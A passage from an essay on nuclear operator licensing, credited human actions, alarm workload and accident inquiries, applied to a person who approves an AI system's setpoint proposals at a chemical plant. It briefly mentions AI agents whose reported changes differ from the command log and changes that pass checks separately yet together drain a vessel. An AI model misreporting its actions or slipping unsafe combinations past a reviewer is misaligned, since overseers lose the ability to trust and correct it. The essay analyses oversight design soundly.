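Companies may write, supervise and mark the written examination themselves, and write the operating test, if they follow the NRC's standards and the NRC approves what they write. The NRC can also insist on setting everything itself. According to the NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), the agency has moved its questions on general reactor knowledge into each site's examination, and now bases its grading of mistakes in the operating test more closely on their importance for safety.

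### Simulators that match the plant

A "plant-referenced" simulator models the systems that operators work with in one plant's control room, including its consoles, and lets them use that plant's procedures. It must respond to their actions as engineers would expect the real plant to. If trainees perform their five manipulations on it, it must also reproduce the reactor's most recent core load, because a new load of fuel changes how the reactor behaves.

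The company has to test the simulator throughout its life and correct any discrepancies. If any failures remain uncorrected when an operating test is due, it must make those results available to the NRC. A draft NRC guide endorses the 2018 edition of the industry standard for such simulators, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Updates Guide for Nuclear Plant Operator Training Simulators*.

Part 55 defines performance testing as comparing a simulator with the "actual or predicted" performance of the plant. Engineers have recordings from the plant itself for start-ups, shutdowns and common faults. For a large break in a coolant pipe, they usually have only calculations, because no such break has happened there. The quality of practice for the worst accidents therefore depends on how accurate those calculations are.

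### Keeping a licence

Passing once is not enough. An operator at a power reactor has to meet several continuing requirements:

| Requirement | How often |
|---|---|
| Shifts worked in a licensed position | At least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter |
| Operating test | Every year |
| Requalification programme, with a written examination | At most 24 months long, with the next one following promptly |
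| Medical examination | Every two years |
| Licence renewal | Every six years |

The shifts count only if the operator holds a position that requires a licence and carries out its duties. Anyone who works too few of these shifts must work 40 hours under a licensed colleague, including a complete tour of the plant, before resuming the job. Operators must also take part in drug and alcohol testing, and may not drink alcohol within the plant's protected area. These rules and the medical examinations cover part of what Sterz and colleagues call self-control.

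Working shifts doesn't maintain every skill, since a reactor can run for months without a serious fault. The standard requalification programme therefore makes operators practise for faults, usually on a simulator. Every year they practise for events such as a loss of coolant or electrical power. Over two years they cover a longer list, which includes failed nuclear instruments and malfunctioning automatic controls. The NRC may instead approve a programme that the company has built from a systematic analysis of the job. A similar programme at the solvent plant would probably reveal any loss of skill in the supervisor.

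The company normally runs the requalification tests, and it has a reason to pass people it needs on shift. The NRC reviews the programme and can give the tests itself, but the check on experienced operators is less independent than that on new ones.

### Why a licence covers one plant

A licence covers only the facility or facilities it names, and only the controls it specifies. Part 55 doesn't explain this limit, but the content of the tests suggests that it exists because plants differ. An operator who passes has shown knowledge of one plant's alarms, failure modes and emergency procedures, and has usually practised on a simulator of that plant. At another plant, the same alarm may call for a different response, and a habit that was safe at the first plant may be dangerous.

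The NRC may waive some or all of the tests for a person with extensive operating experience at a comparable plant within the previous two years. The person must still have learned the new plant's procedures and be qualified to run it.

An operator can't transfer a licence, presumably because the NRC has tested only the person who holds it. If a licensed operator is ill, an unlicensed colleague can't work the shift under that operator's licence. The licence also expires when the operator leaves the company, or when the company decides the operator no longer needs it.

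### Authority to act and refuse

Licensing gives operators some authority because a company can't simply replace them with someone more obliging. The eCFR's *§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements* (2026), part of the new rules for new reactors, generally forbids a company to let unlicensed people manipulate the controls. Part 55 makes an exception for trainees supervised by a licensed operator. An unlicensed manager who disagrees with an operator's decision therefore can't personally reverse it at the controls. The manager would have to persuade or order a licensed person to do it, and that person would be accountable for it too.

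Section 53.740 also covers reactors that follow the load, which means that they raise and lower their output to match demand for electricity. The company may allow this only if something can immediately refuse a demand that could threaten safe operation. That can be a licensed operator, but it can also be an automated control system or an automatic protection system with cautious settings. In each case, the refusal must be able to take effect at once. The solvent plant would fail such a test if its software forwarded the supervisor's rejections to a manager who approved everything.

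A plant's licence conditions and technical specifications limit how the company may run it, and in an emergency those limits may prevent a step needed for safety. Under 10 CFR 50.54(x), a company may take reasonable action that departs from them if the public needs immediate protection and no adequate action within the rules is immediately apparent. Paragraph (y) requires approval from at least a licensed senior operator. Section 53.740(h) has a similar rule for new reactors, but at plants that need no operator action for safety, someone with a more general licence can approve the departure.

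The senior operator is the lowest rank that may approve such a departure. In the draft notice *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), the NRC explained that the decision passes to more senior managers if they are available. These managers don't need a licence or the senior operator's agreement. One argument for this is that a site's emergency director may know things that nobody in the control room does, such as whether people nearby have left. But it also lets a manager who has passed no test on the plant overrule a senior operator who has. An industry template from 2004 required the emergency director to get a senior operator's approval as well. The NRC allowed companies to use this stricter rule but did not require it.

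Even under the looser arrangement, a manager who takes over the decision has made it himself, so it would be hard to blame the senior operator for the result. At the solvent plant, the manager can override the supervisor's rejection, but the procedure still names the supervisor as the responsible person.

Authority also means being able to refuse without punishment. Part 55 does not protect operators who refuse, and dismissal is especially serious for them because it also ends their licence. A separate NRC rule, 10 CFR 50.7, forbids companies from punishing employees for raising safety concerns, or for refusing to do something unlawful after they have pointed out the problem.

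### Information and time

Part 55 tests whether operators can interpret their instruments, but largely assumes that the control room has the right ones. It also requires operators to know about changes to the plant's design, procedures and licence. An operator who can read every gauge may still misjudge the plant if they don't know that engineers have moved a valve.

Part 55 sets no minimum time for responding to a fault, leaving that to the plant's safety analysis. Section 53.740 does protect a supervisor's attention while workers alter the reactor core, for example by loading fuel. A licensed person must supervise them directly, and the company may not give that person any other duties. There is an exception for reactors that refuel while running. A similar rule at the solvent plant would stop the company from giving the supervisor other work while she checked a proposal.

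### The company's own licence

The company, which holds a separate licence to run the plant, must request each applicant's examination, show that it needs another operator, and certify the applicant's training and health. After the NRC has licensed the operators, the company must maintain any simulator it uses, run the requalification programme, and keep each operator's examination answers and results until that operator's licence comes up for renewal. If an operator develops a permanent condition that makes them medically unfit, the company must tell the NRC within 30 days of learning of the diagnosis.

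An investigator looking into an operator's mistake can therefore also examine what the company did. If the operator misread an alarm, the training simulator may have displayed it wrongly, or the requalification programme may have left it out. The company is answerable for those failures under its licence, whether or not the operator was careless.

The emergency rule divides responsibility in the same way. It treats a departure from the licence as the company's action, and the senior operator who approves it isn't solely responsible for it. The solvent plant's procedure, by contrast, gives the company no duties to match the supervisor's.

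Operators still face personal consequences. The NRC can suspend or revoke a licence for a false statement, a wilful violation or any conduct it judges hazardous to safe operation. An operator can therefore lose a licence for being unsafe at the controls through no fault of their own. The criminal penalties in Part 55 apply to wilful violations, including attempts and conspiracies, so they match blame more closely than the English pollution offence, which a person can commit unknowingly.

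### Process plants

None of these licensing rules would apply to the solvent plant, because it is a chemical plant. In the United States, it would probably come under the process safety management standard, 29 CFR 1910.119, which covers sites that hold large quantities of certain dangerous chemicals. The standard requires employers to train operators in how the process works and in its operating procedures, with emphasis on hazards, emergency operations and safe working practices. Employers must provide refresher training at least every three years. They must also make sure that each operator has understood the training, and record how they checked.

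Under this standard, the government does not license individual operators, and employers choose how to test them. One company might give a short quiz, while another might require a week on a simulator. The standard is more specific about authority. Written procedures must state the conditions that require an emergency shutdown and assign responsibility for the shutdown to qualified operators. Employers must also train operators in any process change before startup. Installing an AI system that proposes setpoints would probably count as a change, and so might a major update to it, though nobody had such a system in mind when the standard took effect in 1992.

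Britain's Health and Safety Executive likewise leaves the qualification of operators to employers. Its guidance describes competence as a combination of practical and thinking skills, experience and knowledge. It advises sites with major hazards to link competence to the safety-critical tasks identified in their risk assessments, and to provide refresher training for rare or complex tasks. Its inspectors examine how a company manages competence instead of putting every operator through a government examination.

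This approach makes sense because chemical plants vary much more than reactors do, and a regulator would struggle to write an examination for each one. The people who run a plant also usually know it best. But an employer can't train people to handle a hazard it has overlooked. At Longford, an Australian gas plant that exploded in 1998, operators had completed all their training without learning about the danger that mattered most. AI systems vary even more than chemical plants, so employers will probably qualify most of the people who oversee them too, with the same weakness.

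### How far the comparison with AI goes

Reactor operators rely on instruments they haven't personally verified, but they learn how sensors and automatic controls fail, and practise for those failures. An overseer could learn some of an AI system's failure modes in the same way. For example, a supervisor trained on Joo and Kim's agents would know to compare the changes the agents reported with the command log. But engineers have studied sensors for decades, while any list of a new language model's failure modes is likely to be incomplete.

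The physics of a plant also stays the same. Water at a given pressure always boils at the same temperature, so much of what an operator learned five years ago is still true. AI developers often replace a model within months, and the new version may make different mistakes even though the screen looks the same. The rule about core loads is a partial precedent, because it also deals with an important part of the plant that changes regularly, and the simulator has to change with it. However, engineers can calculate fairly well how a reactor will behave with new fuel. They have no comparable way to calculate how a new language model's mistakes will differ from the old one's, so they have to test it.

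In one respect, an AI system is easier to simulate than a reactor. The solvent company can connect the model it uses to a simulation of the plant, so trainees work with the real model. Covering enough situations is difficult, though. Engineers can usually infer from physical laws what a plant will do between two conditions they have tested. A language model is less predictable, since a small change in its input can greatly alter its answer. Alhazmi's model, for example, did far better once its summary included a figure it could have calculated itself. Outside industrial plants, the surroundings may also be impossible to simulate. A company that uses AI to screen job applicants has no simulator that shows how the rejected applicants would have performed.

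Licensing on the nuclear model, with its annual operating test, would also be excessive for many jobs, such as checking marketing emails drafted by an AI system. It makes more sense where a wrong approval could injure someone before anyone else can notice the mistake.

### What a licence for an AI overseer would test

A licence for the solvent plant's supervisor would name the plant, the AI system and its version. To earn it, she would review proposals from that version on a simulator, with the same display and ninety-second limit she has at work. The examiners would mix sound proposals with unsound ones. Some proposals would combine a harmful change with a persuasive explanation, and others a safe change with a false explanation. At least one exercise would use changes that look safe separately but are dangerous together, like those in Alhazmi's experiment.

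A candidate's score would have to count needless rejections as well as missed errors. Otherwise she could pass by rejecting everything, including changes the plant needed. The examiners would also need new cases each time, since candidates who had seen the old ones might remember the answers without being able to find the faults.

A written exam would test whether the supervisor knows which readings the AI system receives, how it has failed before, and which of its statements she can check against other records. For some of the system's proposals, the correct answer would be that she can't tell whether the change is safe. She would then have to say what she would do next, such as holding the plant steady and calling an engineer. She would not have to explain why the model produced its answer, because nobody could reliably mark her explanation.

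She would also have to work out and make several setpoint changes without the AI system, and repeat this every year. Her licence would be suspended after each model update until she passed a shorter test on cases the new version handles differently. If the developer released a new version every month, the company would have to retest its supervisors monthly or install fewer updates.

Part of the test would have to examine the company. An inspector could ask the supervisor to reject a harmless proposal during an ordinary shift, then check whether the setpoint stayed unchanged and whether anybody penalised her. Simulator test results could also count against the company. If experienced candidates kept failing because the time limit was too short for a proper check, more training would not help, and the company would have to extend the limit before anyone could earn the licence.

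## When a safety case may count on a person

A safety case is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a plant is safe enough to run. Much of the argument concerns equipment, such as a valve that closes by itself when a tank is nearly full, but some may concern people. A credited human action is an operator action that a safety analysis counts on to prevent an accident. To credit an action, a company must show that the operator could do it in time. The operator's licence is not enough, because it covers a general ability to run the plant.

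The shift supervisor's approval functions as a credited human action, though it isn't called one. If the solvent company tells an inspector that its AI system is safe because a person approves every change, the company is counting on the supervisor to catch the unsafe ones.

### Operators in place of automatic systems

Most safety systems in nuclear plants start automatically. In the 1990s the NRC noticed that more companies were counting on operators instead. The Prairie Island plant in Minnesota is one of two cases described in the NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997). A test there in 1995 showed that an emergency water intake could not supply as much water as the design required. The company planned for operators to shut off cooling water to less important equipment after an earthquake. It assumed they would have time because a canal not built to withstand earthquakes would survive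 one for at least an hour. The NRC took enforcement action.

At the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, operators had to switch the emergency cooling pumps to another source of water as a storage tank ran down, which took more than ten manual steps. New procedures in 1996 assumed they would have 11.3 minutes to do this after a small pipe break. The NRC found too little evidence that they could manage it in the worst case, when a valve failed to close automatically. The company's simulator couldn't reproduce that failure, so crews never faced it in trials. The company's analysis also didn't allow for operators' mistakes.

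The NRC had reason to be strict. In 1982, when it was considering whether to require more automation, it assumed that automatic safety controls failed about once in every 10,000 times they were needed, and that trained operators failed about once in 100 during the first, most stressful stage of an accident, according to its *Item B-17*. These were rough assumptions for a cost estimate, but even if they were wrong by a factor of ten, the automatic controls would still be more reliable.

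### Feasible and reliable actions

The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) is a guide for agency staff on when to accept one kind of credited action, the kind that operators take outside the control room during a fire. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged the cables of safety equipment and of its backups. The NRC later required companies to keep such equipment apart, for example with a barrier that could withstand fire for three hours. Some companies did not meet this requirement and planned instead to send operators out of the control room to work valves and circuit breakers by hand.

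An action is feasible if an operator can complete it in the time available. It is reliable if different crews can do so with a high success rate under somewhat varying conditions. An operator who succeeds in one attempt out of three has shown that the action is feasible, but that success rate is too low for a plant to depend on. Similarly, if the supervisor catches one bad proposal in front of a visiting inspector, she has shown only that catching bad proposals is feasible.

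The time available runs from the first sign that someone needs to act until the harm occurs. In that time, the operator has to work out what is wrong, decide what to do, collect any tools, walk to the right place, act, and check that the action worked.

The NRC also has criteria for the things an operator depends on. Most of them have an equivalent at the solvent plant:

| Criterion | What the nuclear company should show | Equivalent for the supervisor |
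|---|---|---|
| Indications | Instruments reveal the need to act, guide the action and confirm that it worked | The downstream level, before and after each change |
| Environment | Heat, smoke, noise, radiation or darkness will not prevent the action | A control room where she can concentrate |
| Equipment | The operator can reach the equipment, and the fire will not have damaged it | A reject button that works even when the AI system has a fault |
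| Communications | People can talk to each other, even in breathing apparatus | A way to reach an engineer at night |
| Procedures | Written instructions cover when and how to act | Written grounds for rejecting a proposal |
| Training | Everyone who may have to act has practised | Practice with unsound proposals |
| Staffing | Enough qualified people are available, with no conflicting duties during the fire | Somebody else runs the plant while she checks |

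Under the staffing criterion, an operator who may have to close a valve during a fire can't also be fighting that fire. The criteria don't cover whether the operator has the authority to refuse, presumably because the procedures direct the operator to act.

Under the criterion on indications, operators should have enough different instruments to notice when one is wrong. But a single faulty pressure signal can corrupt both the pressure reading and any figure a computer calculates from it, and the two wrong numbers may look normal together. Similarly, if an AI system's proposal and its paragraph of reasons both rely on the same bad sensor, they will probably agree with each other, so the supervisor needs a reading from a source that doesn't depend on that sensor.

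### The timed demonstration

A company should not rely on an action until a crew has completed it in a timed demonstration. The NRC wants an established crew chosen at random, and not only from those who have just finished training. The company may not lay out the tools in advance, and if the plant's valve wheels tend to be stiff, the crew has to work with stiff wheels. As far as possible, the control-room staff should diagnose the fire from realistic alarms on a simulator, find the right procedure and summon the people they need. Every stage counts towards the total time.

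If the crew takes too long, the company can change the plan, for example by adding people or storing equipment closer to where it is needed, and then try again. It may also be able to show that its estimate of the time available was too pessimistic. Otherwise it has to protect the plant another way, such as with fire barriers and automatic sprinklers. Crews should repeat the demonstration periodically for complicated actions, because the plant and its staff change.

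A successful demonstration shows that a task is feasible, but to show that it is reliable, the company must also show that there is time to spare. Nuclear plants rehearse without smoke, and in a real fire the operators may also face locked doors, wet floors, broken radios and colleagues in the way. People differ in strength, memory and how they respond to pressure, so another crew may be slower than the one in the demonstration. The spare time should also let an operator make and correct a mistake.

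In 2004 the NRC asked a panel of six experts how much extra time would be enough. In one example, two operators had to protect a cooling system during a fire. This took them 24 minutes in an imagined demonstration, and the experts' estimates for a real fire ranged from 28 to 46 minutes. In a harder version, the fire had already closed three valves and the demonstration took 32 minutes. The experts thought a real fire would add between 11 and 28 minutes. They concluded that the time available should be at least twice as long as the demonstration took.

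The NRC published this figure as an illustration and does not require it. Six people, most of whom worked for the NRC, arrived at it by judgement. They found no data they could use directly, but they had seen evidence that people underestimate how long such work takes. In an extreme case, a task that planners expected to take 30 minutes took nearly 90 in a fairly realistic demonstration.

### Reviews and response times

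The NRC does not examine every human action in this much detail. *Guidance for the Review of Changes to Human Actions* (Higgins, O'Hara and colleagues, 2007) describes a two-phase review. Reviewers first estimate how much a changed action matters to the plant's overall risk and rate it high, medium or low. They then examine the working conditions in detail for high-risk actions and in less detail for medium-risk ones. Low-risk actions get a minimal review or none. A company could sort its uses of AI in the same way.

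The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) specifies how much time a plant's design must give operators before a safety analysis may count on them. If the design can't provide that time, the action has to be automatic. The 1984 edition, as the NRC quotes it, allowed operators to perform a safety action only where a single error in one manipulation would not take the plant beyond its design requirements. The solvent plant would probably fail this test, since one wrong click can put an unsafe change into effect.

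An industry paper on digital control systems, which the NRC (2008) published with its staff's comments, divides the standard's response time into the time until the first indication, the time for diagnosis, and the time for manipulation, with at least one minute for each separate manipulation. The industry wanted to allow very little time for diagnosis if two or more alarms pointed to the same procedure. The NRC's staff doubted this, because a serious fault would set off a cascade of alarms and slow diagnosis. Almost all of the supervisor's work is diagnosis, so a company that timed only her click would wrongly conclude that she could approve thousands of changes a day.

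In 1995 an advisory committee told the NRC not to adopt the 1994 edition of the standard as its answer to the question of automation, because the standard's technical basis was not available for review. The committee was in much the same position as the supervisor, since it was being asked to approve something it couldn't check. The current edition, the ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019, reaffirmed 2024), also covers how companies should validate and track the times they claim.

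The NRC has also limited which operator actions a safety case can count on when a fault disables several digital systems at once. According to its *Manual Operator Actions in Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses* (2014), commenters asked the NRC to accept actions outside the main control room, or in procedures other than the emergency ones, but it made no change.

### What an alarm response is worth

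Chemical companies often use layers-of-protection analysis, which treats each safeguard as a layer that sometimes fails. Suppose a valve at the solvent plant sticks open once in ten years, and the operator who should respond to the high-level alarm fails one time in ten. The vessel will then overfill about once in 100 years. Adding an automatic cut-off that fails one time in 100 reduces this to about once in 10,000 years.

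Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives one in ten as the typical chance that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to respond correctly to an alarm. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and continued monitoring, one in 100 may be achievable, but no better. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool for judging whether an alarm response qualifies for a one-in-ten credit. The tool does not cover a double credit, which would be one in 100. Under the HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* (2020), a company that claims an alarm response reduces risk by more than a factor of ten has to treat the alarm and the operator together as a safety instrumented system, which falls under the same engineering standard as an automatic cut-off.

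Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities only works if the layers fail independently. According to Chambers's (2016) slides on HSE's approach, HSE would not accept a claim of credit for an operator who relies on the ordinary control system's sensor and alarm, or who has other demands on their time. This test is hard to pass because operators at chemical plants almost always have other tasks under way when an alarm sounds, according to the Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011). The supervisor would fail on both counts, because she has a plant to run and much of what she knows about each proposal comes from the system she is supposed to guard against.

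HSE also passes on industry guidance for alarms that a safety case relies on. Each alarm should have a simple, obvious written response that never varies, and the operator should be trained in it. The alarm should stay in view for as long as it is active, and the company should state and verify the workload the operator can handle. A response of this kind would be difficult to write for an AI proposal, because the right answer depends on the state of the plant.

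### How many alarms one person can answer

An operator has to notice an alarm, investigate it, choose an action, carry it out and watch whether it works. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association, a British-based industry body, publishes an alarm guide called EEMUA 191. According to ABB, the guide recommends an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Emerson's *Make Some Alarming Moves* reports that the similar American standard, ISA-18.2, treats one alarm every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable and two as the most an operator can manage.

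The IChemE's *Lead process safety metrics alarm rationalisation*, drawing on these sources, defines an alarm flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes, lasting until the rate drops below five. Floods have contributed to accidents. Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips* says an operator may be able to keep up with ten alarms in ten minutes for a short time if they are simple.

Many plants exceed the limits. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) reports on 37 operator consoles in refineries and petrochemical plants during normal operation. About a third met the EEMUA recommendation, and about a quarter had one to two alarms every ten minutes, which EEMUA calls manageable. The rest, about two-fifths, had more. Plants can therefore meet the limits, but doing so takes effort.

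### Forty proposals an hour

Suppose the solvent company extends its AI system to the whole site. The system now proposes 40 changes an hour, and better displays have cut the time for a proper check from 20 minutes to 6. These numbers are invented, but a company could measure its own.

Forty proposals an hour, at six minutes each, require 240 minutes of checking. The supervisor can spend 90 seconds on each proposal, or check ten properly and let the other 30 through. She can manage ten an hour only if she is never interrupted, takes no breaks and never has to read anything twice. If the company allows a margin equal to the time needed, as the NRC's panel suggested for fires, each proposal takes 12 minutes and she can check at most five an hour.

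These rates can be compared with the alarm limits, although a proposal is not an alarm. Five proposals an hour is just under one every ten minutes, which is about EEMUA's limit. Ten an hour is 1.7 every ten minutes, close to the maximum manageable rate in ISA-18.2. Forty an hour is almost seven every ten minutes. The match at the lower end is partly luck, because it depends on the six-minute figure, which was invented.

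A limit on the average rate is not enough, because proposals may arrive together. If three arrive at once and each expires after 15 minutes, the supervisor will finish checking the third after 18 minutes, even without any margin. The company also needs to limit how many proposals can wait at a time, or make unchecked proposals expire without taking effect. Letting them expire this way is safe only if the plant can do without the proposed change.

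The company could hire more people, but to check 40 proposals an hour it would need four supervisors at a time with no margin, and eight with the margin. Each of the eight would see only an eighth of the changes. In Alhazmi's experiment, five changes that had each passed a check together drained a vessel, and eight people working separately could easily miss a combination like that. The company would need to assign one of them to look at the changes as a whole.

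Even with enough time, the supervisors are not a strong safeguard. Suppose the company slows the system to five proposals an hour, day and night, and one in 1,000 is unsafe, or about 44 a year. If the supervisors fail one time in ten, HSE's typical figure, about four unsafe proposals will take effect each year. If they fail one time in 100, HSE's best figure, one will take effect about every two years. These estimates may be optimistic, because HSE's figures describe someone responding when action is needed, often after an alarm, whereas the supervisor has no signal showing which proposal is unsafe.

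Not every unsafe change causes an accident, and the plant may have other safeguards. But if the company has removed or weakened those safeguards because a person now approves every change, it has made the mistake the NRC warned about in 1997.

### Reactors that do not depend on their operators

The Part 53 rules for new reactors include a class of plant called a self-reliant-mitigation facility. Its safety case may not count on a person at all. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* (2026), a plant belongs to this class if the NRC finds that its design meets five criteria:

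1. It meets the safety limits without relying on human action to control an accident.
2. The risk assessment reaches acceptable results without relying on human action either.
3. In the division of work between people and machines, no function required for safety relies on a credited human action.
4. The plant responds to accidents using only features that credible human errors can't disable, and that don't need anyone to step in when equipment fails.
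5. The analysis finds no important human action that the plant needs for defence in depth, the practice of having several layers of protection in case one fails.

The fourth and strictest criterion requires the plant to stay safe even if its operators do the wrong thing, not just if they do nothing. A design can meet it through natural behaviour, such as a reaction that dies away as the fuel heats up, or through equipment that blocks harmful commands.

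These plants still have operators. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators* (2026) requires the company to ensure that operators can understand the plant's data, evaluate emergency conditions, direct other staff, carry out their part of the emergency plan and notify the authorities. They must also be able to start a reactor shutdown from the necessary locations. The company trains and examines them and reports their names to the NRC every year. It must also ensure that the design continues to meet the five criteria, so it can't later modify the plant in a way that makes safety depend on the operators.

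Operators trained to shut down a reactor are a useful extra safeguard even when the reactor is safe without them, as long as the company doesn't count on them. A safety analysis covers only the events that its writers thought of, and an operator may notice one they missed.

### Proving the person or changing the design

To make its case under these rules, a company must either show that the person is a reliable safeguard or design the system so that it doesn't need a human safeguard.

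The solvent company could show that its supervisor is a safeguard by adapting the simulator exercises from the licence test. It would pick a supervisor at random on an ordinary night, send her proposals at the normal rate and time her. It would then add a margin to her time and slow the AI system down until the work fitted into the hour. The company would use her failure rate in such trials to work out how much the safety case could rely on her, and other safeguards would have to provide the rest of the protection.

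The company could design the system so that it doesn't need the supervisor by fitting the downstream vessel with its own level sensor and a valve that closes automatically when the level is too high. Neither she nor the AI system could override the valve. It would work whichever combination of changes had filled the vessel, and whatever reasons the AI system had given for them. It would not protect against a hazard that the engineers had overlooked, and closing it might cause trouble upstream, so the company would have to analyse those effects too.

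The second way works best where a sensor can measure the harm, but no sensor can detect that an AI system has rejected a good job applicant for a bad reason. An employer using such a system has to show that its reviewers catch these errors, or stop relying on the reviewers and limit what the system may decide.

The choice also affects what the supervisor can be responsible for. If trials have shown that she and her colleagues can reliably catch unsafe proposals when reviewing five an hour, and she approves an unsafe one while working at that rate, it is reasonable to hold her to account and perhaps to blame her. If the plant relies on the valve, she still has to do her job and explain what she did, but an investigator looking into an overfilled vessel would start with the people who designed and maintained the valve.

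## What accident inquiries found when operators were blamed

After an accident at a nuclear or process plant, the company, the manufacturer or the government often gives the first account of what went wrong, and that account often blames the operators. An official inquiry may then spend months working out what those operators could have known and done. Many inquiry findings concern one of the four conditions (authority, information, time and competence), though inquiries rarely use them as a checklist.

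### A hazard the operators had never understood

On 25 September 1998, a vessel burst in the oldest of three gas plants that Esso Australia, an Exxon subsidiary, ran at Longford, Victoria. The explosion killed two men and injured eight, and most of Victoria lost its gas supply for about two weeks. The state government set up a Royal Commission, which *An AcciMap of the Esso Australia Gas Plant Explosion* (Hopkins, 2003) describes as the most powerful kind of inquiry it could have chosen.

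The Victorian Coroner's *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery* quotes the Commission's findings. The vessel was a heat exchanger, in which hot oil warmed a colder liquid, and it normally ran at about 100°C. At about 8.20 that morning the pumps that circulated the oil stopped, and the operators could not restart them. Cold liquid kept flowing, and by 9.30 the exchanger had cooled to about -48°C and ice had formed on equipment that was usually too hot to touch.

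Steel at ordinary temperatures bends or stretches before it breaks, but when it is cold enough it becomes brittle and can crack suddenly. For this equipment, the danger began at roughly -27°C. The supervisors shut the plant down at about 11 o'clock because a second exchanger nearby was leaking, then decided to restart the hot oil to warm the leaking exchanger. Some of the oil reached the first exchanger. Its shell warmed faster than its end, the metal expanded unevenly, and a weld cracked. The escaping vapour drifted about 170 metres to some gas-fired heaters, which ignited it.

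The safe response was to cut off the cold liquid as soon as the pumps failed to restart. But warming a frozen vessel looks like the obvious remedy to anyone who doesn't know that cold can make steel brittle.

Esso blamed the operators, and its final submission to the Commission singled out James Ward, who had been at the control panel. *Sit-in at Esso gas plant after worker blamed for explosion* (Marshall, 1999) reports the company's claim that Ward had failed to respond adequately and "just waited" for others to investigate. Marshall was writing for a socialist website with no sympathy for Esso, but the state's premier, who was usually hostile to unions, was just as scathing and called the submission "stupid", according to Hopkins in *A Corporate Dilemma*.

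Some evidence supported the company. An alarm at 8.20 warned that the pumps had shut down, and the Commission found that Ward had apparently ignored it. He didn't ask a colleague, Ron Rawson, to restart them until 8.29. Earlier he had told Rawson to close a bypass valve, which made the cold liquid even colder. Ward didn't know that the level of this liquid in another vessel had gone off the top of the scale.

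The Commission attributed most of this to the way Esso ran the plant. Operators had worked for days with alarms active in the same part of the plant, and had come to see them as a nuisance. They had no system for identifying which alarms were critical. The previous shift had acknowledged the high-level alarm but didn't mention it at the handover. The current procedures didn't cover the loss of hot oil. An out-of-date manual, the "Red Book", included an instruction to shut down the vessels that produced the cold liquid if this happened, but it didn't explain why, and nobody used the manual any more.

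Esso had also missed several chances to discover the hazard. Every year from 1995 to 1998, it budgeted for a hazard and operability study of the plant, a systematic search for everything that could go wrong, but it never carried one out. It had done such studies on the other two gas plants. In 1992 it had moved its engineers to Melbourne, about two hours' drive from the site. Esso argued that the engineers could follow the plant from there through a data link, but the Commission thought that operators had lost the informal conversations they used to learn from. A month before the explosion, the hot oil had stopped flowing in a similar way without disaster, and nobody reported it.

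The Commission concluded that neither the operators nor their supervisors knew the danger, because Esso had not trained them to recognise it. One of Esso's witnesses, a chemical engineer, disputed this. According to Marshall, he said the workers had known of the danger and had since blocked it from their minds so they could sleep.

The workers' actions that morning support their claim that they didn't know of the danger, although people accused of causing two deaths have a motive to deny knowledge. Ten people were near the two exchangers when the steel broke, and people usually move away from a vessel they expect to burst. The staff who dealt with the leak had more than 200 years' combined experience at Longford. The judge who later sentenced Esso said that only one man had recognised the danger, a maintenance fitter called Vandersteen. He had learned about it in the Navy, and he left the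 area by bicycle just before the explosion.

The judge was slightly too sweeping. A production coordinator, Mike Shepard, said he had realised that an impact could fracture very cold metal. He tried to reduce the flow of hot oil through the exchanger, but Ward misheard his instruction over the radio and did not adjust the right controller. Even so, Shepard apparently didn't tell anyone to get away.

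Esso's operators had passed tests on this subject. *Competence Assessment and Major Accident Prevention* (Wright, Berman and Turner, 2003) describes how the tests worked. If an operator gave a wrong answer, the trainer explained the point again, asked whether the operator now understood, and ticked the item off if the operator said yes. Operators told the inquiry that it took courage to say no. They correctly answered that a certain valve was there to prevent "thermal damage", but they had copied the phrase from the training manual and did not know what it meant.

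Other staff had been taught even less. *Gas commission highlights safety problems* (Spindler, 1999) reports that another control-room operator, Grant Cummings, testified that in 17 years nobody had taught him the minimum safe temperatures of the equipment. A simulator exercise like those reactor operators take would probably have exposed the problem in an afternoon, since an operator who doesn't understand thermal damage will restart the oil.

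The operators at Longford clearly lacked competence. Their information was patchy because the handover was poor, the level was off the scale and the engineers were missing. They had about four hours between the loss of the pumps and the explosion, but the time did not help because they had no idea what they should be worrying about. They also had authority to shut the plant down, though Ward testified that their first job was to deliver gas on time.

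In 2001 a jury convicted Esso on 11 workplace safety charges, and the judge fined it a record two million Australian dollars. He called the explosion "the responsibility of Esso; no one else", and later said that Ward had acted properly and bravely. By then Ward had left the company and his marriage had broken up. Hopkins recounts that the court awarded each of Ward's two children $100,000 for the harm they suffered from the way Esso had treated their father. Ward is a clear example of Elish's "moral crumple zone", except that the attempt to shift the blame onto him failed.

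### Instruments that gave the wrong picture

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators' main problem was a misleading control panel. On 28 March 1979 the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut itself down as it should. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure. It should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light on the panel went out when the valve received the signal to close. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, and no instrument showed its actual position.

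Within a few minutes, the operators made things much worse by sharply cutting the flow from emergency pumps that had started automatically to replace the lost water. Their training had stressed the danger of filling the system completely, and the gauge they relied on showed a rising level. The level was rising because steam forming elsewhere was pushing water towards the gauge. Meanwhile, the reactor core ran short of water, and much of the core melted. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones.

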